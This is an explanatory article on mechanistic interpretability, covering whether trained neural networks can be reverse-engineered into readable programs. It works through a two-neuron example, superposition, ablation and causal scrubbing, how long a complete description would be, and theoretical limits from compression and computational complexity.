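# Reverse-engineering neural networks into human-readable programs

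## The goal of reading a trained network as a program

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program made almost entirely of numbers, hundreds of billions of them in a large language model. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers. The field's most ambitious goal is to translate a trained network into ordinary code that computes the same thing, with named variables and comments, so that a programmer could read it. Researchers set out this goal in 2020 for a network that classifies images and soon extended it to language models. They still disagree about whether it is achievable.

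### How a network computes

A network receives its input as a list of numbers and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The neuron passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which researchers often call "weights" for short. The parameters stay the same once training ends, while the activations change with the input.

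Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each of them 0 or 1, and two neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(1·a + 1·b + 0)
- h₂ = ReLU(1·a + 1·b − 1)
- output = 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0

If a is 1 and b is 0, the activations are 1 and 0 and the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. If both are 0, so is everything else. Nine unlabelled numbers fix this behaviour. A person who works through them can supply the labels and write the network out as a program:

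```
count = a + b                # how many inputs are on
both  = max(0, count - 1)    # 1 only if both are on
return count - 2 * both      # 1 if exactly one is on
```

The full goal is to do this for a large language model.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which have a few more parts. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers, in a table. Each embedding starts a running sum at its token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and treat it as a communication channel, because every later part reads from it and adds its result back in. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head picks out certain earlier tokens and copies something about them into the current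 token's sum. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and consist of neurons much like the two above. After the last layer, another table turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 attention layers alternating with 96 MLP layers.

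### Weights that nobody wrote

Training starts from random parameters. A program gives the network an example, such as the opening of a sentence, and compares the output with the right answer, which in this case is the next token. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error, adjusts each one a little in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next example. After a very large number of these steps, the network predicts well.

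The training procedure optimises only accuracy, and many sets of numbers are equally accurate. Multiplying the weights and bias leading into h₁ by 3 and dividing the weight leading out of it by 3 changes the little network's parameters but not what it computes. So one cannot interpret a single weight without knowing what it connects. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

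One also cannot safely guess a network's mechanism from its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise elephants by skin texture more than by shape, and others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

### The comparison with a compiled program

Reverse engineering a compiled program poses a similar difficulty. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a long string of machine instructions without the comments and usually without the variable names. Someone who has only the binary must work backwards. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) likened a network's weights to compiled instructions and its neurons to registers, the processor's small storage slots, which a reverse engineer has to name one by one. Chris Olah, a co-author, developed the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the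 Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The last column below applies it to the two-neuron network.

| Ordinary software | Neural network | Two-neuron example |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Parameters | The nine numbers |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | The wiring, and the rule "multiply, add, replace negatives with zero" |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations | The values of h₁ and h₂ for one input |
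| Variable | Neuron or feature direction | h₁ as `count`, h₂ as `both` |

Olah compares networks to programs to address the worry that a network accepts too many inputs to be understood. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of only ten tokens, so nobody will understand a language model by trying inputs and noting what happens. Ordinary software also accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, but people can understand it because the code is a description whose length does not grow with the number of inputs. A network's parameters are a finite description too. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but Olah notes that compiled operating systems are also very large and that people often manage to understand them in the end. However, programmers built those operating systems out of separate pieces that other programmers had to maintain, and much of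 that order survives compilation. Size alone may not prevent reverse engineering, but a large network without such order might still be too hard to understand.

The comparison also led Olah to the view that the central task is to divide the activations into variables that one can understand separately. A reader cannot understand a line such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so a reader must understand the activations to interpret the weight.

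Unlike a trained network, every compiled program had source code that somebody wrote, so a reverse engineer of software knows that a readable version is there to recover. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes learning as a compiler whose source is data. The program a network runs therefore never existed as text, and the idea that it has a readable version is a hypothesis. The essay does not treat this as fatal, and argues that people slid from "nobody can write the weights by hand" to "nobody can understand them", which is a stronger claim.

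### Features, circuits and superposition

The first large attempt to find a network's variables concerned InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Starting in 2020, the online journal Distill ran a series of short articles intended to go through the model neuron by neuron. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), gave the field much of its vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable task. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights can be read almost like a line of code, with strong connections from wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and from window detectors at the top.

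The definition of a feature remains unsettled. If any function of the input counts, so does an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat", which Olah finds unsatisfactory. If only properties that people can put into words count, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have no concept for. Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a network's activations decompose, whether or not anyone understands them. Under that definition, a full list of the readable program's variables could include some that nobody knows how to name.

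Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they optimised to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shape common to all of them. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which the reader cannot examine separately.

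The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that the layer after the clean car detector spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish the two features, and the network needs fewer neurons.

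Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. In one case, a network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

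Rare features interfere with each other less often. Suppose five features are represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, a neuron that reads a neighbouring direction receives cos 72°, or about 0.31, when it should receive 0. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove an error this small. If the features on both sides are active together, the error doubles to about 0.62 and becomes hard to distinguish from a real signal, but this seldom happens when features are rare. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional space can hold a great many features with little interference.

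This memory layout is very awkward for anyone hoping to read the network as a program. Ordinary software tends to keep one thing in one place, partly because processors work on whole bytes. Olah argues that functions like the ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, similarly push networks towards one feature per neuron. That push is evidently not enough in language models, where Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and it faced a new challenge in 2026.

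### Testing an explanation

A plausible explanation of a circuit may still be wrong, so researchers test it by intervening on the network. The basic test is ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and comparing the outputs. In the two-neuron network, setting h₂ to zero leaves the output correct for three of the four inputs but changes it from 0 to 2 when both inputs are on, which supports the label `both`. In a real network, a neuron's activation may rarely be zero, and forcing it to zero can cause damage unrelated to the neuron's function. Mean ablation avoids some of this damage by substituting the neuron's average activation.

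To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives, and parts of it are necessary if ablating them as well destroys the behaviour. When ablation replaces activations with their average, Gao (2025) says in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the test is stricter if that average is taken over the whole training text rather than over examples of the task. This is presumably because an average over task examples still carries information about the task.

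Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. An unfaithful explanation can still give the right output for every input tested. For example, "take the difference between a and b and drop the sign" gives the two-neuron network's output for all four inputs. But when a = b = 0.5, it predicts 0 while the network outputs 1, because the network adds its inputs and never compares them. An unfaithful explanation of a language model could likewise pass thousands of tests and fail on an unusual input that matters.

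Two further checks come from work on InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of changing its weights. In the Distill series, researchers also read the curve-detecting algorithm out of the trained weights, then used its main ideas to build a working version from scratch, setting the weights by hand.

### The full goal and more modest ones

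The original ambition appears in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They contrasted this with most interpretability research, which looks for a simple explanation of an entire network's behaviour. A year later Elhage and colleagues, writing about transformers, compared the task to turning complicated binaries "into human-readable source code". Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Full understanding was long the primary focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a turn towards nearer-term safety work.

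Much useful research inside networks has a smaller aim. Some of it starts from a concept the researcher has chosen and looks for activations that track it. Other methods take a single answer and look for the parts of the input that influenced it most. Applied to the two-neuron network, the first approach would show that "both inputs are on" can be read from h₂, and the second that the output for a = 1, b = 0 depended on a. Both findings are true, but someone could know both without knowing how the network works. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals, without deciding beforehand which concepts will turn up.

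Researchers differ on how much a "full" understanding must include. Sharkey and colleagues require only enough knowledge of the mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end. Gao wants to understand networks fully, but concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. A commenter on Gao's essay objected that a large model absorbs too much detail about the world for one person to hold in mind. The commenter argued that looking up the relevant part of the model for each question would not solve this problem, because a perfect answer also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah suggests a practical approach of understanding small portions rigorously and extending outwards from them.

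In an early study, Elhage and colleagues rewrote transformers with a single layer of attention heads as tables of three-token patterns. One pattern raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in", and another raises "bay" after "keep … at". A head that handles both must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores the link from "keep" to the present token separately from the link from "keep" to the next one. The researchers regard this as a bug in the model, and its cause is visible in the weights. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one of a head's tables has about 2.5 billion entries. They concluded that they understood such a model the way one understands a large database, with no mystery left about the algorithm but far too much content for anyone to hold in their head. These models also had no MLP layers, which contain two thirds of a standard transformer's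 parameters.

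## What a complete description of a large model would contain

A complete description of a large language model would be a runnable program. Given the same text, it would assign nearly the same scores to possible next tokens as the network does, and a programmer could understand the purpose of any line. Nobody has written such a program for a large model, but work on smaller networks gives a fair idea of the parts it would need.

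### The parts of the program

The program's variables would stand for features. Olah considers variables more basic than tidy functions. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but one whose memory nobody has divided into meaningful variables seems "terrifying" to him. The description would also need to cover both what activates each variable and what the variable does downstream, which Sharkey and colleagues treat as separate things to explain. For example, a feature that activates on French text might raise the scores of French words or prepare the model to translate.

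In a complete description written as a program, functions would represent circuits, each computing some features from others. Lookup tables would hold facts, because no rule derives "Lima" from "Peru". Much of a network's behaviour probably fits neither form. For example, several weak influences may together make a word more likely, which is most accurately written as a weighted sum. Comments would give the evidence for each line, and a header would state which inputs the code covers and how much accuracy it loses compared with the network.

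The following ten lines are fictional, and their numbers describe no real model:

```
# Range: English questions under 200 tokens. Error: adds 0.004 to the average loss.
asks_capital = feature(81207)   # active after "capital of"; label predicts 93% of variance
country = feature_group(15544)  # which country the text named; swapping it swaps the answer
CAPITAL = {"France": "Paris", "Peru": "Lima", ...}  # 188 entries, from MLP layers 14-17
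def capital_score(word):        # heads 18.3, 21.7; ablating both removes 96% of the effect
    if not asks_capital: return 0
    score = 6.1 * (word == CAPITAL.get(country))
    score += 1.4 * (word == largest_city(country))  # heuristic; favours Sydney for Australia
    score += 0.3 * recently_mentioned(word)         # heuristic; no cleaner rule fits
    return score * (0.4 if in_quotation else 1.0)   # reason unknown; fitted to 40,000 cases
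```

The loss in the header is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. After "The capital of France is", the word "Paris" gets 6.1 points from the table and 1.4 for being the largest city, while "Lyon" gets none. If the table has no entry for Palau and the text hasn't mentioned some other town, only the largest-city line separates the candidates, so the program answers Koror when the capital is Ngerulmud. A reader could predict that mistake without running the model. The last line is less satisfying because its author fitted the number without knowing the reason for it. A finished program might contain many such lines and should mark them.

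Entries of this kind exist for small models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into thousands of simple parts. One part responds to certain linking verbs, such as forms of "to be", and works with another part to detect the word "it" followed by one of these verbs.

The header matters as much as the code below it because a label that performs well on one body of text may fail when the data change, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay raised the more awkward possibility that every small region of the data has a good explanation but no single explanation covers them all. A complete description would then be a large collection of programs, each with its own header, and a reader would need a rule for choosing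 among them.

### How long it would be

If a model with a trillion weights were rewritten as a program with one line for every thousand weights, the program would have a billion lines. Someone who spent five seconds on each line, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 475 years to read it.

The Linux kernel is among the largest pieces of software that people maintain together. Michael Larabel of Phoronix counted more than 43 million lines in version 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). At five seconds a line, the same reader would need about 20 years to read that version, and would never finish the kernel because it grows faster than one person can read. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) put the growth at around 400,000 lines every two months, and the reader gets through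 only about 350,000 in that time.

The ratio of a thousand weights to a line is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Weights per line | Lines for a trillion weights | Reading time for one person | Size relative to Linux 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 billion | about 4,800 years | 230 times |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | about 475 years | 23 times |
| 10,000 | 100 million | about 48 years | 2.3 times |
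| 100,000 | 10 million | about 5 years | a quarter |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million | about 6 months | a fortieth |

The four-layer model gives one real figure to compare with the guess. It has about 28 million weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, and Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with 9,972 parts in use, or roughly one for every 2,800 weights. If one line could describe each part, and if the ratio held for a much larger model, a trillion weights would take about 360 million lines and 170 years.

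That is probably too optimistic. The program would need more lines to explain how the parts combine, and each part is still two lists containing 1,536 or 3,840 numbers in total, depending on the layer. The 9,972 parts together hold between about 15 and 38 million numbers, so splitting up the weights did not by itself make the description much shorter, if at all. The description gets shorter when a person replaces a part's numbers with a phrase such as "'it' followed by a linking verb", but this is useful only if the phrase loses little.

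A program with one ten-word line for every thousand weights would have room for roughly 1% of the information the weights store. A thousand weights at 8 bits each take up 8,000 bits, while ten words at about ten bits each carry about 100. Such a program could still work if much of the rest is noise or repetition, or if the reader already knows what the words refer to, so that the program can mention Paris without describing it. The next section covers the theoretical question of whether descriptions this short exist.

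By dividing the work, a thousand people could read a billion lines in about six months, though each of them would have read only a thousandth of the program. Whether they would then understand the model depends on what one means by understanding.

### Three standards of full understanding

The first comment on Gao's December 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* distinguishes three possible meanings of "full understanding". In the first, one person can hold the entire model in mind and answer arbitrary questions about it without delegating them to another system. In the second, a person can answer any single question correctly, given plenty of time to look things up. In the third, a person can give a well-supported answer that falls short of proof.

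The commenter thinks that a large model has too much detail to hold in mind at once, and that possible hidden structure rules out perfect answers even to single questions. That leaves answers that are well supported but unproven. The commenter used to be more hopeful about these, but now thinks that self-repair and negative heads make them hard to get in practice. In self-repair, later parts of a network change their behaviour when a researcher ablates an earlier part, and make up for some of the loss. A negative head is an attention head that lowers the score of an answer that other parts raise. Suppose three heads each add 4 points to the score for "Paris" and a later negative head subtracts half their total, which leaves 6. If a researcher ablates one of the three, the other two add 8, the negative head subtracts 4, and the score falls to 4. The test shows a drop of only 2 points, although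 the ablated head had contributed 4.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes the debate as between ambitious interpretability, which seeks a full understanding of networks from the bottom up, and pragmatic interpretability, which starts from safety tasks with measurable results. The commenter's last objection is that if a good but unproven answer is enough, there is no clear reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter likes most of the research and wants it to continue, and mainly dislikes advertising a goal that is probably impossible.

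The program's length supports the commenter's claim that nobody could hold all of it in mind. Even if each line covered 100,000 weights, the program would have ten million lines, which would take five years to read and be too many to remember.

Once a program has been written, its size seems a weaker reason to think that people could not use it to answer a particular question. Linux programmers do not hold the whole kernel in mind. To find out what affects a variable, they search for the lines that use it, and they can mostly rely on no other line affecting it. The parts of a neural network are not separated in this way, because they all add to the same residual stream. Whoever writes the program would therefore have to measure how much it leaves out.

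Even a tiny average error would not prove that the description was complete. The 0.004 in the fictional header could mean that predictions are slightly inaccurate everywhere, or that they are right except on one token in a thousand, where the loss is 4 higher. Hidden structure that raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million would add only 0.00001 to the average. So the commenter is right that measuring average error cannot give a perfect answer. But some unproven answers are better than others, and a program that covered every part of a model with a small error, as far as researchers could measure it, would still be far more ambitious than an explanation of one behaviour.

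### Measuring completeness

Gao proposes to measure two things, the quality of the features and the faithfulness of the circuits.

To test a label describing when a feature is active, a researcher gives it to a second person or a language model, who uses only the label and a text to guess the feature's activation at each token. The researcher then replaces the real activations with these guesses and runs the rest of the network. If the network predicts as well as before, the label captures everything about the feature that matters for those texts. For a complete description, the labels would have to pass this test for all features at once, with each layer's input containing the errors of the layer before.

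To test a circuit, researchers can mean-ablate everything outside it and check how much the loss rises. They can also use activation patching, in which they run the network on an altered prompt, say one that asks about Peru instead of France, and copy in the circuit's activations from the original prompt. If the network then answers "Paris", the circuit carries the information about the country.

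Scores from such tests are averages, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) stresses that each one refers to a particular population of tests, which includes the choice of prompts and sometimes of components. Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from the whole model are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits Gao's team isolated. A high score on hand-picked circuits is therefore weak evidence of how completely the model can be explained.

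Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, is stricter. It tests whether each part carries only the information that the explanation assigns to it:

1. State, for every part of the network, which property of the input its activation carries. List the parts that supposedly do not matter.
2. Choose an input at random.
3. For each part, choose another input at random that shares the stated property, and copy over the part's activation from that input. For a part that supposedly does not matter, any input will do.
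4. In a deeper network, work backwards from the output and apply the same rule at every layer that the explanation covers, so that each copied activation itself comes from swapped ones.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average loss with the original network's.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the hypothesis was that h₁ carries the number of inputs that are on and h₂ carries whether both are on. When a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 1. The only other input pair with the same count is a = 0 and b = 1, so we can replace h₁ with its value there, which is also 1. We can replace h₂ with its value on any pair where the inputs are not both on, which is always 0. These replacements leave the output at 1. The output also stays the same for every other starting pair, so the hypothesis passes.

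Suppose someone had labelled h₁ "at least one input is on" instead. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the rule now permits a swap with a = b = 1, which gives h₁ = 2 and an output of 2 rather than 1. Starting from a = b = 1, two of the three permitted swaps give h₁ = 1 and an output of −1 rather than 0. On average over the four inputs, a third of the swaps produce an output off by 1.

Researchers often convert the result to a scale on which 100% means no damage and 0% means the network does no better than with its outputs shuffled at random. With squared error as the loss, shuffling raises the loss here by 1/2, and the wrong label raises it by 1/3. The wrong label therefore recovers (1/2 − 1/3) ÷ 1/2, or a third, of the performance.

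Causal scrubbing does not test whether an explanation is useful to a reader. The hypothesis that every part carries the entire input passes perfectly, because the only permitted swap is with the same input. Similarly, a program that copied out the weights would be completely faithful but no easier to read than the network. A measure of completeness must also take length into account, and mathematical proofs offer one way to do this. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by checking every input, but that proof is very long. An explanation that captures real structure allows a shorter one. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross recalls setting out to prove things about networks and later coming to see the proofs as a measure of how good an explanation is.

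### Scores on the strict measures

In the December 2025 essay, Gao wrote that every existing technique got "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone could devise. Researchers therefore had to use weaker measures, including the averaging test that Gao's team applied. Gao still thinks the work should continue, and sees progress as moving to increasingly strict measures.

Four months later, Bushnaq and colleagues reported results on a stricter test of their four-layer model. For each token, a second network estimates which of the 9,972 parts the model needs, selecting 205 on average. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then leave the output unchanged. The test requires this for any combination because two parts may cancel each other out, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one alters it.

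| What the researchers kept | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed parts, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the parts with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only the parts with importance above one half | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column expresses the loss as a percentage of the original network's training. A value of 27% means that the altered network predicts as well as the original did 27% of the way through training. On this scale, an increase in loss of about 5%, from 2.71 to 2.84, is equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training.

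The researchers then searched for the partial removals that would do the most damage, measured by how far the predictions diverged from the original model's (0 means identical). The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the altered network was much worse than this uniform guess. The researchers acknowledge that their decomposition is not at all robust at this level, though they argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

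These scores are above zero for a model with 67 million parameters, but the parts tested were still lists of numbers that nobody had replaced with written descriptions. A program written from the descriptions would presumably score lower. For large models, the only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is from GPT-4. When a single layer's activations were replaced with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

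Another recent method puts its explanations into words and works on large models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations at a single layer in English, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The rebuilt activations scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means a perfect copy.

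The score overstates how much the descriptions explain. They can make plainly false claims about the text, such as naming a king it never mentions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that false claims became more common as the reconstruction improved in a rerun of the method on three open models.

A high score also does not require a description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a model trained to rebuild activations from only the last 12 tokens of the original text scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for a version of the method that wrote descriptions. Much of the score therefore reflects information about what the model has just read. Even an accurate description of this kind would correspond to the values of the program's variables at one moment, without the functions that computed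 them.

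## Theoretical limits on a short and faithful description

A program with one ten-word line for every thousand weights would hold about an eightieth of the information in the network it describes. Several theorems limit how short an accurate description can be, and others address how hard it is to find one. Most apply to all possible networks or only to perfect explanations, so researchers disagree about what they imply for a trained language model.

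### Compression

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make the best-known version of the argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp should fit in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If anyone could write that paragraph, they reason, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

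Most functions have no short program, because there are far more functions than short programs. Rao (2025) notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that there are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of k bits or fewer. For example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that return yes or no for each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. So fewer than one in eight million of these functions has a program of 1,000 bits or fewer, while a full list of any function's answers takes only 1,024 bits.

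Rao also proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some input. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The result follows almost directly from this definition, because a program that matches the model on every input can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The proof doesn't establish how complex a particular network is. The size of the weight file gives only an upper limit, and no general procedure can compute the exact value.

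The usual reply is that trained networks are not typical functions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network can handle new data only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and that such regularities make shorter descriptions possible. For example, a record of a pendulum's positions can be arbitrarily long, but an equation and the initial conditions are enough to reproduce it. But networks trained on randomised data may memorise it without learning to generalise.

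This reply shows that a successful network has some structure, but not that anyone can shorten its weights 80-fold. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats the training of language models as lossy compression. If that is right, the weights are already a compressed version of the data, and there may be little room to compress them further. Engineers often store weights at 4 bits instead of 16 with little loss of performance, but this shrinks them only fourfold.

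A short exact description might also be useless to a reader. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, so in principle its training code, the rules of the game and the seed for its random numbers determine every weight, and all of this would fit in a small file. The network is therefore simple by Rao's measure, but a reader could learn almost nothing from the file about how the network chooses a move. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how hard a program is to read or how long it takes to run.

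A newer theorem brings in performance. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system cannot combine a complex environment and good performance with an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is:

*prediction loss + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer, given the question*

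All three quantities are averages, measured in bits. If the right answers take 4,000 bits to specify and the model's loss is 1,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation of how the model handles one question needs about 3,000 bits, or roughly 430 characters. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

For language models, the bound is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Writing out an answer specifies it, so the answer's complexity exceeds its length by at most a constant. For a one-page answer, the minimum explanation length set by the theorem is therefore not much more than a page. The theorem rules out a faithful one-line account of a chatbot, but not a billion-line program. The bound can be higher for image generators, whose outputs contain millions of bits. As Suzuki and Wang acknowledge, the theorem also applies only to completely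 faithful explanations, whereas the kind of program described earlier would be approximate, with its error stated in the header.

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument about rare cases. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those situations. A long program can list the exceptions, so the argument applies mainly to paragraph-length summaries. But it also limits how much an author can shorten a program, because leaving out exceptions could leave out the risky cases.

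*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the much stronger claim in its title. Neither Hinton's remark nor the counting argument supports it. People's failure to write rules for recognising objects shows that the rules are hard to find, and researchers have since found some inside networks, such as InceptionV1's curve-detecting algorithm.

### Many weak connections

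Another objection is that many parts of a network connect weakly to many others, and training has tuned these weak connections as well as the strong ones. A few large flows of information account for much of the output, and progressively smaller ones adjust it. Researchers tend to explain the large flows because those are easiest to find. They might label every major feature that an image classifier uses to tell dogs from cats, swap the two sets of features, and find that the classifier still partly recognises the original animal.

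Suppose a neuron has one incoming connection that contributes 1 to its sum and 10,000 that each contribute either 0.01 or -0.01 at random. The weak contributions mostly cancel, but their total still typically has a magnitude of about 1. Ablating any single weak connection changes almost nothing, yet an explanation that mentions only the strong one leaves out about as much of the neuron's input as it covers.

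In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured how such effects combine in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, where the answer is "France". This usually made the model prefer "France" to "Paris", while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 influential neurons.

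In the example Yavuz plotted, the effect grew neuron by neuron, not all at once. Across the questions, the sum of the neurons' separate effects typically accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, though the subsets' actual effects were about a fifth smaller than the sums. This supports the view that influence is spread out, but if small effects mostly add, a program can record them as a weighted sum, which is tedious to read but understandable. However, the 12 neurons were among the most influential, so the result is little evidence about the thousands of weaker ones.

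Some common tools rely on the assumption that weak effects can be ignored. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a few features from a large dictionary. One popular version keeps a fixed number of the most active features and discards the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses this version assumes that features are rarely both weakly active and important.

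The assumption would be harmless if the discarded remainder were noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the maxim that one can interpret a network only at a chosen scale of precision, because a maximally precise explanation would also describe a lot of noise. Researchers can test whether the remainder is noise, since removing noise should not make predictions worse. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, weakening the seemingly unneeded parts made predictions much worse, so the remainder was not just noise, at least in that model and with that decomposition.

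### The cost of finding circuits

Even if a readable description exists, finding it could take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which also make up a transformer's MLP layers. The paper treats a circuit as a set of neurons and calls the set sufficient if deleting all the other neurons leaves the network's output unchanged.

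The obvious way to find the smallest sufficient circuit is to test every subset of neurons. Yavuz could do this for 12 neurons, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, which would take 40 trillion years to check at a billion per second. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether another method could always avoid an exhaustive search.

| Task | For one input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
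| Find a set of at most a given size whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a set of at most a given size that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it cannot lose | Fast | Unknown |

"Fast" means that the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the network. No fast method exists for the NP-hard tasks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. One can check a proposed answer to an NP-complete task quickly, here by running the circuit on the input. The first task is harder when the circuit must work on all possible inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit could mean searching through every input. This is one reason a circuit can pass every test on a dataset and still fail on other inputs.

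Finding the smallest circuit is still hard in general when the network is shallow or its weights are small. It is also hard in general to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is as close to the minimum as the researcher likes.

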